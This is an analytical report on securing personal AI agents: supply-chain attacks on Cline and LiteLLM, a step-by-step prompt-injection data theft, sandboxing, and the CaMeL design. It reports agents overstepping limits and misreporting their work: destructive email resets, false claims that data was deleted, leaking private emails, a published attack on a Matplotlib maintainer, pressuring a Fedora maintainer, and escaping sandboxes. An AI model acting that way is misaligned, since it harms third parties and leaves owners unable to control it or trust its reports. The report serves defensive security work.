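The attacker seems to have been active before the publication, so the publication is probably not to blame for what came next. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to one public issue, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* dates that issue to 28 January. Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. Cline could have prevented the theft by reading his report within the first 27 days.

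Cline replaced its publishing credentials after Khan's post, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the stolen one working. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff checked npm's page of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had valid credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

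At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous release except for one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the right token. It also apologised to Khan and called its response time "unacceptable".

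StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The program normally gets about that many in eight hours, based on the figure of around 90,000 weekly downloads in one of the reports in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Automated systems would have made some of those downloads, so fewer than 4,000 people were probably affected. The attack did not affect the editor extensions, which most users have.

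Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rated the impact low, and OpenClaw is not malware. But the attacker chose what to install, and the same added line could have installed the password stealer from ClawHavoc.

### What would have stopped it

Any one of several controls would have broken the chain. The costs below are rough estimates for a team of one to three people.

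| Control | What it prevents | Cost to a small team | Best placed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shell for an agent that reads strangers' issues | Text in a title turning into a command | Minutes, and a less capable helper | Developer |
| No shared cache in release jobs | A minor job tampering with a release | A few minutes more per build | Developer, or GitHub by default |
| Separate credentials for test versions | A test credential publishing the main product | An hour or two | Registry |
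| No uploads by stored token | A stolen token publishing anything | An afternoon to set up trusted publishing | Registry |
| Someone who reads security reports | A known flaw staying open | Little time, but every week | Developer |

Shell access is the easiest problem to fix. An agent that sorts issues needs to read them, look at the code and write a comment. If it can do nothing else, a malicious issue title might make it post a silly comment, which a maintainer can delete. Khan recommends this restriction, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Developers who use an agent on a public project should assume that strangers will write part of its instructions.

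The npm registry was better placed than Cline to stop the upload. Cline's normal releases carried signed provenance from the build service, but StepSecurity noted that version 2.3.0 had none. StepSecurity's monitoring system detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Unlike the xz attacker, the Cline attacker had no right to publish, so an ordinary check of the release's origin would have exposed it. But few users check provenance before installing an update. npm could hold back a release that lacks the provenance its predecessors had and ask the maintainers to confirm it.

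Trusted publishing, which uses short-lived credentials instead of stored tokens, would also have helped, but only if Cline had revoked its old token. Endor Labs writes that Cline had already set up trusted publishing and that the stolen token bypassed it, while Cline listed the switch among the repairs it made afterwards. Either way, the old token still worked on 17 February. A registry could prevent this by rejecting stored tokens as soon as a project switches to trusted publishing, so that developers wouldn't have to find and delete the right token themselves.

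Only the developer can answer a security report, and a hobbyist may find a reply harder to promise than any technical measure. Cline advertised its compliance with a security standard and had a dedicated address for reports, but still missed four messages. A developer working alone could at least name a second contact for researchers to try if the first doesn't reply.

### LiteLLM: the same theft from a bigger package

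LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Many agent frameworks build on it, so people can have it installed without knowing it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of it to PyPI that searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, then sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security tool that looks for known flaws. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the project's build system ran Trivy, which attackers had already compromised. This seems to have given them a credential for publishing LiteLLM, and they uploaded directly to PyPI. According to Datadog Security Labs, the break-in was part of a longer campaign that had also passed through npm and the security company Checkmarx. Passwords stolen in one break-in can be used to carry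 out the next.

Sources disagree about the scale. LiteLLM wrote that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported more than 40,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more reliable because it runs the servers.

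The bad LiteLLM versions were available for about a third as long as Cline's and got about 30 times as many downloads. PyPI received its first report after 1 hour 19 minutes. If downloads came at a steady rate, people and build systems had fetched about 60,000 copies by then, which no response to that report could have prevented.

LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing afterwards. This would have left no long-lived token to steal, but it would not have been enough if Trivy had run in the same job that publishes releases. Trivy could then have used the short-lived credential, so the scanner and the release need separate jobs. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its build system this way, and a small project can do the same for free.

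A small developer whose agent depends on LiteLLM needs to avoid installing a bad version. A lock file lists the exact version and fingerprint of every component, so a new release doesn't enter the project until the developer chooses it. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the attack because it used fixed versions, but PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. Creating a lock file takes one command, and it protects the developer's computer and any ready-made image. It usually doesn't protect people who install the agent from PyPI, because their computers work out the versions afresh. To protect them, the developer has to specify exact versions in the package itself.

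PyPI can block a malicious package for all users at once. Anyone can report a package as malware, and 13 people reported LiteLLM. When the same attackers compromised another package, telnyx, three days later, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but it still came 3 hours 42 minutes after upload. Alpha-Omega supports the posts of the two PyPI security specialists who handled both cases. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so funding two more specialists would be worthwhile.

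PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions less than, say, three days old. It is free and would have protected users from both the Cline and the LiteLLM releases. But a cooldown only helps if a bad release is detected during the delay, so some people would still have to install new versions early, or automated monitors would have to catch everything.

The delay also applies to security fixes. OpenClaw published its advisory about the control page a day after releasing the fix, so a user with a three-day cooldown would have kept running the vulnerable version for two days after details of how to attack it became public. Update tools such as Dependabot therefore skip the wait for security fixes by default, but they can do this only if the developer has published an advisory that identifies the release as a fix.

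## NanoClaw: a small code base that relies on isolation

NanoClaw is a much smaller personal agent than OpenClaw and always runs in a container, whereas OpenClaw runs directly on its user's computer unless someone turns on the sandbox. Gavriel Cohen, a former developer at the website company Wix, began writing NanoClaw on 29 January 2026 because he found existing agents powerful but dangerously insecure (Fortune, 2026). He works on it with his older brother.

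In *Don't trust AI agents*, Cohen (2026) also objects to OpenClaw's size. He put it at about 400,000 lines of code in February, with more than 70 outside libraries, and argued that nobody had reviewed all of it. NanoClaw had about 3,000 lines, which he thought a competent developer could review in an afternoon. That is optimistic, since four hours would allow about five seconds a line. But at the same pace, OpenClaw would take one person 13 weeks of full-time work, and much of the code would have changed by then.

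NanoClaw also depends on a lot of code outside its 3,000 lines. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit built around the company's coding agent, Claude Code, manages sessions and condenses old conversations. Anyone who reads NanoClaw's own code in an afternoon still has to trust that toolkit, the container software and the operating system.

Cohen keeps the core small by accepting only bug fixes, security fixes and simplifications. New features come as skills that work differently from most on ClawHub. Each contains instructions and a working example, and a coding agent merges the code into the owner's copy of NanoClaw. A user who never connects WhatsApp doesn't have to run WhatsApp code. The policy also spares the maintainers most of the feature requests and proposed changes that swamped OpenClaw.

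The drawback is that every installation ends up different. Cohen expects owners to review the code before merging it, which doesn't help people who can't program. Security fixes could also be harder to deliver, because they have to fit thousands of customised copies that the maintainers have never seen.

NanoClaw began as a hobby, but by May the brothers' company, NanoCo, had raised $12 million and was selling an assistant to businesses. Help Net Security's *NanoCo lands $12 million seed funding, launches enterprise assistant built on NanoClaw* reports that NanoClaw had nearly 29,000 GitHub stars and more than 250,000 downloads. NanoCo can now afford to hire security staff, but Cohen built the containers before any investor made an offer.

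### What the agent can reach

NanoClaw's *Security model*, as it stood in August 2026, assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed and that the agent will then follow whatever instructions the attacker wrote. The design is meant to limit what such an agent could do.

Each active session gets its own container, which the host computer deletes when the session ends. Inside, the agent sees a folder for that session, a workspace it shares with other sessions in the same group, and some shared code that it can't change. It can't see the user's home directory or login keys. It runs without administrator rights, and it can read its own settings but not edit them. To give it another folder, users must first add that folder to a list stored where no container can reach it. If there is no list, the agent gets no extra folders.

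NanoClaw also keeps passwords and keys out of the container by storing them in a separate program on the host, the OneCLI Agent Vault. When the agent checks the mail, it sends a request containing a placeholder, and the vault's gateway adds the real key as the request leaves the computer. An attacker who controls the agent won't find the key in any of the container's files, but can still use the mail account through the agent while the session lasts. If the vault isn't running, NanoClaw doesn't start the agent, which is safer than falling back on real keys.

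The network is less well protected. NanoClaw configures programs in the container to send their traffic through the gateway, but a program can ignore that setting and connect to any address directly. An optional lockdown removes the direct route, but it is off by default because it breaks tools that can't use the gateway. Cohen criticised OpenClaw for leaving its sandbox off, and his own project makes a similar compromise with the network, though it exposes much less.

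For its own components, NanoClaw follows the "cooldown" that PyPI recommends, waiting three days before it accepts a new release of an outside library. It also lets only four approved packages run code during installation. These two rules would have blocked a dependency that carried the kind of instruction the Cline attacker added.

### The same idea from a large company

The chipmaker NVIDIA offers isolation as a separate layer, called OpenShell, that other people's agents can run inside. NVIDIA's NemoClaw package installs OpenShell, puts an agent in it and connects a model. The default agent is OpenClaw, but by October 2026 NVIDIA also supported Hermes and LangChain's Deep Agents Code.

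OpenShell enforces its rules from outside the agent's process. NVIDIA contrasts this with guardrails inside an agent, where the program being guarded is also the guard. The rules cover four areas, according to NVIDIA's overview:

- Files: the agent can open only the listed paths. OpenShell uses Landlock for this, the Linux feature that the xz attacker tried to disable.
- Processes: a filter on requests to the operating system stops the agent from gaining administrator rights.
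- Network: the agent can contact only approved destinations.
- Models: requests to a language model go only to approved providers.

The file and process rules are fixed once the sandbox is created, but the owner can change the other two while the agent runs. Network rules can specify which program may make which kind of request to which part of a site, so an agent could be allowed to read a calendar but not add to it. NanoClaw and OpenShell handle credentials in much the same way. NVIDIA's diagram of NemoClaw shows the agent holding placeholders while a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credentials.

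The most attractive feature for a developer with no staff is that an existing agent can run in OpenShell without changes to its code. For users who have never opened a terminal, NVIDIA publishes a long prompt to paste into a coding agent, which then installs NemoClaw and asks permission at each step. Setting up container software was one of the obstacles for OpenClaw's less technical users, so the prompt may do more good than another security feature.

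OpenShell is still new. NVIDIA released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March 2026 and at first warned against using it in production. In November the company gave OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts much of the software behind online services. Barkley (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that hundreds of organisations have used it. The foundation accepted OpenShell as a "Sandbox" project (CNCF, 2026). This label means the software is experimental and has nothing to do with isolation.

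The donation makes it less risky for small projects to depend on OpenShell, because it is now harder for NVIDIA to abandon or redirect it. But the cost and management effort of running the business version across a company looked considerable, according to LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026).

### Why two people can promise a boundary

A developer who relies on a container can tell users, "The agent can't open your tax returns unless you give it that folder." Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it applies whichever model the user picks, and a tester can check it by trying to open a file.

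*How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise at Anthropic in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training and filters had little basis for detecting the attack, because the instructions came from the user. A boundary that kept the keys out of the agent's reach would have blocked every attempt.

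A small team also benefits because Linux developers and container companies fix flaws in the isolation software, so the agent's developer mainly has to keep up with their updates. Anthropic found that the standard isolation tools in its products held up, but the parts its engineers had built around them failed. Similarly, the two sandbox flaws that Cyera reported in OpenClaw were in the code that connected it to OpenShell.

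NanoClaw has connecting code of this kind too. When a user sends the agent an attachment, a program on the host writes the file into a folder that the agent controls. A hijacked agent could replace that folder with a link to somewhere else on the computer to make the host write the attacker's file there, so the program checks for such links before it writes anything. These few hundred lines would be a good focus for a paid audit.

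A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer, so a serious flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Cohen's claim that "the agent can't escape it regardless of configuration" is therefore too strong. Sekaran and Selajev, in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, describe a stronger alternative, the microVM, which is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Docker, the container company, sells microVMs as Docker Sandboxes and worked with Cohen to run NanoClaw in them. Docker presents the result as secure by default, though it is one of NanoCo's investors.

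More capable models will test these boundaries harder. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. To make an honest promise, a developer therefore has to name the boundary and commit to updating it promptly.

### Leaking without leaving the container

Cohen told VentureBeat that a prompt injection in NanoClaw can do damage only in "the container and its specific communication channel". An injection could still do a lot of damage through that channel.

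Suppose an agent can read its owner's email, browse the web and send messages. The owner asks it to find the plumber's invoice, look up whether the price is normal and send the total to a flatmate. One email in the search results comes from an attacker and contains hidden instructions. If the model follows them, the theft might go like this:

1. The agent searches the mailbox for messages from the owner's bank. It has permission to search the mailbox.
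2. It copies an account number from one of them.
3. It opens a web page at an address belonging to the attacker, with the account number added to the end of the address. It has permission to open web pages.
4. The attacker reads the number in the web server's log.

The agent never left its container, opened a forbidden file or saw a password. Adding the network lockdown wouldn't necessarily help, because the request would go through the gateway looking like any other page visit, and an agent that browses freely needs to visit pages nobody has approved in advance. On a NanoClaw installation without the lockdown, the attacker wouldn't need the browsing tool, since a shell command could send the data directly.

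Security writers use the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Email alone supplies the first two. The table shows what happens when the developer removes one ability at a time, assuming that the network lockdown is on and the remaining tools are the only way to send data out.

| Ability removed | What the user gains | What can still go wrong | What the user loses |
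|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Strangers' emails can't reach the agent, and it has no mailbox to leak | A hostile web page can still steal what is in the chat or workspace | Most of the reason for having this agent |
| Browsing the web | No leaks through web addresses, and no hostile pages | An email can still make the agent message the attacker | Price checks and anything else that needs current information |
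| Sending messages | No leaks by message, and no embarrassing emails in the owner's name | The theft above still works, because it used the browser | Automatic replies, though the agent can leave drafts |
| Browsing and sending | No obvious route out | The agent can still give its owner false information | Everything except searching and summarising |

Removing messaging, the ability that looks most dangerous, doesn't stop the theft in the example. Only the last row comes close to a guarantee, and even there link previews can leak data. Many chat apps fetch a preview of any link they display. If the agent answers its owner with a link to the attacker's server that contains the account number, the app may send the number there before the owner clicks. To prevent this, the developer has to turn previews off or strip links from the agent's answers.

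Milder restrictions leave the agent more useful. It could message only the owner and a short list of contacts, including the flatmate, and browse only a dozen price-comparison sites. But lists of approved sites need care, as Anthropic learned with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file contained instructions for the agent to upload the user's documents there with the attacker's account key, and the proxy let them through because the address was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that carry any credential except the session's own, and it treats approving an address as granting access to every function available there.

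NanoClaw can also ask the owner first, holding a request that uses a stored credential until an administrator has seen its destination and part of its contents. This suits an agent that sends two emails a day but works poorly for one that makes hundreds of requests, because people stop reading the prompts. Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts.

Splitting the work between two agents is probably the best trade-off for a personal assistant. One reads the mailbox and can talk only to the owner, while the other browses the web and never sees the mail. The owner has to pass information such as a plumber's price from one to the other, which is a nuisance but takes only a few seconds. NanoClaw supports this if the owner puts the two agents in separate groups. Agents in the same group share a memory folder, so an instruction planted in one session can affect every later one.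 In February Cohen wrote that nothing an agent does can outlast its container, but by August the project's documentation listed poisoned memory as a remaining danger.

### Designs that limit what hidden text can do

A container limits what the agent can reach, but a hijacked model can still choose any action within those limits. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent that narrow this choice, based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

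| Pattern | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Little more flexible than a set of buttons |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads any outside text | It can't change the plan after learning something new |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Poor at comparing documents |
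| Dual model | One model plans and never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | More complicated to build |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | The program must anticipate what the data will look like |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes text the model no longer needs, such as the original request, before the next step | Less context for the answer |

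With "plan, then execute", the agent in the example would commit to finding the invoice, looking up the usual price and messaging the flatmate. The hidden instructions couldn't add a search for bank emails, but they could still change the contents of a planned step, for instance by making the agent report a false total or put something private in its web search.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, including an email assistant, but don't measure how many tasks each design completes. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents with narrower jobs. Narrower agents suit a small developer's budget, but people installed OpenClaw because it would attempt any task.

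*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that develops the dual-model and code patterns furthest. The first model sees only the owner's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and turns it into a short program. In the invoice example, the program would find the plumber's email, have a second model extract the total from it, look up the flatmate's address in the contacts and send the message. The second model has no tools, so if it follows the hidden instructions in the email, the worst it can do is return a wrong answer.

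A wrong answer could still end up somewhere harmful. If the program took the recipient's address from an email, an attacker could supply a different one. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy. A policy for sending email might require that the address came from the owner or the contacts list, or that the recipient was already allowed to see the contents.

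The security property is that untrusted data can't add steps to the program or rewrite it, and no tool runs with values that its policy forbids, given their sources. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the second model, as long as the owner's request is honest, the interpreter has no bugs and the policies are right. The property doesn't cover false information, so the agent could still tell the flatmate the wrong price. Some information may also leak indirectly, for example if the program visits a website only when a private value is above a certain amount.

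The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a suite of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking accounts, with 629 attack tests. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with the security property in force, a surprisingly small drop from the 84% completed by the same kind of agent without a defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much model input and output, which raises the bill for users who pay by the amount of text. These figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones may write better programs.

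CaMeL can't freely do tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text, a limit the average doesn't show. If the owner says, "Do whatever Anna asks in her email," the first model can't plan the steps because CaMeL treats the email's text as untrusted. Personal assistants often get requests like this. The system could show Anna's instructions to the owner and ask for approval, but that brings back the problem of people approving everything.

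Filters that try to detect malicious text are much easier to add, and they don't restrict what the agent can do. Adaptive tests, in which the attacker rewords the text after each failure, have shown that these filters can't reliably keep out a determined attacker. The model's own resistance also weakens under repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A filter is still useful if it is cheap to run, since it stops careless attackers, but a developer shouldn't base a security promise on it.

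### What to write and what to borrow

One or two people can do a good deal to secure an agent with ordinary programming and no research. They can run the agent in a container by default, give it access to only one folder, restrict whom it can message, and block the agent that browses the web from reading the mailbox. For a narrow job such as filing invoices, they can also write the steps themselves, so that the model only extracts amounts and dates. Cohen had the containers working within a month of starting.

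Small developers shouldn't write their own isolation software. NanoClaw uses containers from Docker or Apple and a credential store from OneCLI. Even experienced programmers do the same. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototype sandboxes for existing coding agents. One uses WebAssembly, a technology that browsers use to run untrusted code, and the others use Apple's containers and a virtual machine package from Microsoft. All three follow the same protocols, so an agent can switch between them, and the simplest takes two commands to try.

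CaMeL is harder for small developers to adopt. A hobbyist could copy the split between two models in a few weekends, but the guarantee also needs an interpreter that tracks every value and a sensible policy for every tool. A home-made interpreter would be the kind of custom component that failed at Anthropic. The released code is meant for reproducing the experiments and is not a maintained product. A supported version with ready-made policies for email, calendars and browsing would be a strong candidate for a foundation that wants to give small developers something they can't build themselves.

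## Agents of Chaos and the Matplotlib incident: how agents behave in use

A container can keep an agent from reading its owner's tax returns, but it doesn't limit what the agent writes to other people. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a written attack on a volunteer who had refused its code. The same month, researchers gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and invited people to make them misbehave. Most of the harm in both cases came from access the owners had granted on purpose.

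### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran each agent day and night on its own rented virtual machine. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an openly released Chinese model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could change any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. They exchanged messages with their owners, each other and the rest of the group on Discord, a chat service.

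Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It proposed resetting its whole email set-up, asked the researcher to confirm when it should have asked its owner, and went ahead. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website, and he had to reinstall the agent's mail software.

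Another researcher told Ash that he urgently needed to trace some lost messages. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. A different agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it unredacted, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details.

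Some failures mainly wasted money and computing time. When a researcher asked Ash to watch a file, it started two background programs with no instruction to stop and reported that the setup was complete. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for about an hour. Even an ordinary request to check email and respond when appropriate led an agent to keep replying to messages it had already answered. Fixing that took several days of rewording.

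Shapira and colleagues counted "at least ten significant security breaches". They gave no tally of unsuccessful attempts, so the count can't be turned into a failure rate. They wanted to show that such failures happen, not how often, so a single example was enough. Their online timeline lists 16 case studies and labels eight "harmful" and four "defensive". In one of the defensive cases, an agent refused to hand over its configuration files.

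### What Steinberger's objection leaves standing

Besides objecting to the missing guardrails, Steinberger points out on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers shared each agent with people its owner had no reason to trust, although OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent. He is right, and Shapira and colleagues accept the point. They call their setup "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system" and acknowledge that it went against OpenClaw's security advice.

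His complaint that they used "no sandboxing" is weaker, because the agents ran on isolated machines, away from anyone's personal files. That isolation didn't protect the emails, since the agents needed to read and send email to do their job.

The study is therefore poor evidence of how often a careful owner's agent will fail, but much better evidence that an agent can fail to distinguish its owner from a stranger with a plausible story. Careful owners should worry about this too. The leaks happened on Discord, but any assistant that answers email also receives messages from strangers, even if nobody else can join its chat. The study also gives owners a reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own work.

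Some of these failures had a fairly simple fix. Discord attaches the sender's account ID to every message, so a few lines of ordinary code could have checked who was asking before any tool opened the mailbox.

The agents were also less independent than the study's title suggests. They rarely scheduled work for themselves and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when the owners had told them to act alone.

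### The refused code and the blog post

The owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent in the Matplotlib incident, told it not to ask. Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh is one of its volunteer maintainers. As Willison (2026) recounts, the agent's GitHub account proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal.

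In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners. Writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have, and he saw no point in spending that effort on teaching an agent. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

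The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words. The post named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Some of the post's content was invented. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and apologised.

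Shambaugh had two advantages that most targets would not: he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, and he had time to write a reply the same day.

### What the operator said

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to find projects, write code, answer comments and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the post drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

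The operator had taken some care over security by running the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which it adds to the model's input on every turn. MJ Rathbun's copy described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate trickery. It is unclear who wrote the worst lines, because OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

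Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, too quickly for a person to have researched and written it by hand.

This pattern shows that software was doing the writing, but it doesn't rule out a short instruction from the operator. The operator's denial doesn't rule one out either, because it is anonymous and contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, but nobody outside has seen the logs that would confirm it.

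He thinks it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack, because easy, untraceable personal attacks are a danger either way. It matters more to someone designing an agent. A harness that held every public post for approval would probably have prevented the attack if nobody ordered it, but an operator who had ordered it could have approved the post with one click.

Another agent behaved similarly to MJ Rathbun. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes how it wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer editors who had banned it.

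### An agent in Fedora's bug tracker

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to a contributor who seemed to be running an agent on their account. The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports for software the contributor didn't maintain. It had closed other reports before a fix reached Fedora's users, or dismissed them with comments that only repeated what the reporter had written.

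The most serious problem was in Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The account submitted an incorrect fix, and when a maintainer objected, it kept posting machine-written justifications until the maintainer gave in. The Anaconda team later reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in version 45.5, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

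The contributor replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that the agent was not his. Fedora removed the account's group privileges, as the Linux news site LWN reported in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*. If the contributor is telling the truth, whoever ran the agent faced no consequences.

This incident did less harm to any one person than MJ Rathbun's post, but it may be the more useful warning. Nobody insulted the Anaconda maintainer, who ran out of patience before the agent stopped arguing, much as the accounts that pestered Lasse Collin about xz wore him down. Arguing with a reviewer used to take up the contributor's time as well, which kept most people from doing it for long.

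Fedora's AI policy makes the human contributor responsible for whatever an AI tool submits. This is sensible, but it achieves little when the human denies being involved. It's FOSS reports that Fedora had been discussing mandatory two-factor login since the xz attack, but had only recommended it to some of its most trusted packagers. The bug tracker has separate accounts, which may not support two-factor login.

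### Who could have stopped each one

| | Leaked emails in *Agents of Chaos* | Attack on the Matplotlib maintainer | Fedora bug reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Keep strangers out of the agent's chat | Read posts before publication, or switch the agent off | Protect the account, if someone stole it |
| Harness author | Check the sender's account before opening the mailbox | Hold public posts for approval | Hold changes to other people's bug reports for approval |
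| Model provider | Train the model to be warier of strangers | Train the model to refuse personal attacks | Very little, since each comment looked like normal work |
| Hosting platform | Very little | Require agent accounts to name an operator | Let only a package's maintainers close or reassign its bugs |

MJ Rathbun's operator was in the best position to prevent the Matplotlib attack but did the least to prevent it. The model companies could have helped. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked on their websites. But the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Companies also can't monitor an openly released model that runs on somebody's own computer.

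The harness was a better place than the model to prevent the email leak, because it can check the sender's account whatever story the sender tells, whereas a model has to judge each story on its merits. Fedora was best placed to prevent the problem in its own case, since its permissions apply to any software a stranger brings. Tighter permissions would mean that some helpful volunteers have to wait for a maintainer to close a bug for them.

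### Why good conduct is so hard to promise

A small developer usually has no say in how a company trains the model an agent uses, and the user can switch to another model. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured how the choice of model affects the success of attacks that try to plant lasting instructions in an agent's files, with 30 cases for each type of file. Against OpenClaw's skill files, the attacks succeeded 23.3% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.7% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another agent set-up blocked every attack on its main instruction file with GPT-5.4 but let 60% through with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

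A developer who tested only with GPT-5.4 could have published that perfect score in good faith, and it would have misled everyone who chose a cheaper model.

Test results for one agent don't carry over to related agents either. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compared OpenClaw with five variants. Attempts to get at credentials never succeeded against OpenClaw in those tests, but succeeded 86% of the time against the variant QClaw.

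The model company can also change the model without consulting anyone who builds on it. If the new version complies more readily with requests from strangers, every agent that uses it will too.

Testing for all this is expensive. Even 300 clean runs only put a failure rate below about 1%. Testing ten kinds of bad behaviour on three models to that standard would take 9,000 runs, which would cost $4,500 at an assumed 50 cents each. Someone would also have to judge the results, because rude emails and excessive resets are hard to detect automatically. At one minute per run, that is 150 hours of reading. The developer would have to repeat much of this work for each new model.

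Even then, the developer would have tested only the ten behaviours they had thought of. Few hobbyists are likely to test whether their coding assistant would blog about a volunteer who rejected its code.

### What larger developers publish

Large companies can afford these tests, but few of them publish the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. It found clear documentation of outside testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

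Only four agents had a published safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own models. Nearly all the other agents ran mainly on those three companies' models. Developers who build on someone else's model therefore have almost no published examples to copy, even from well-funded firms.

The index covers only public information, so some companies may run tests and keep the results private. But users can't rely on results they can't see.

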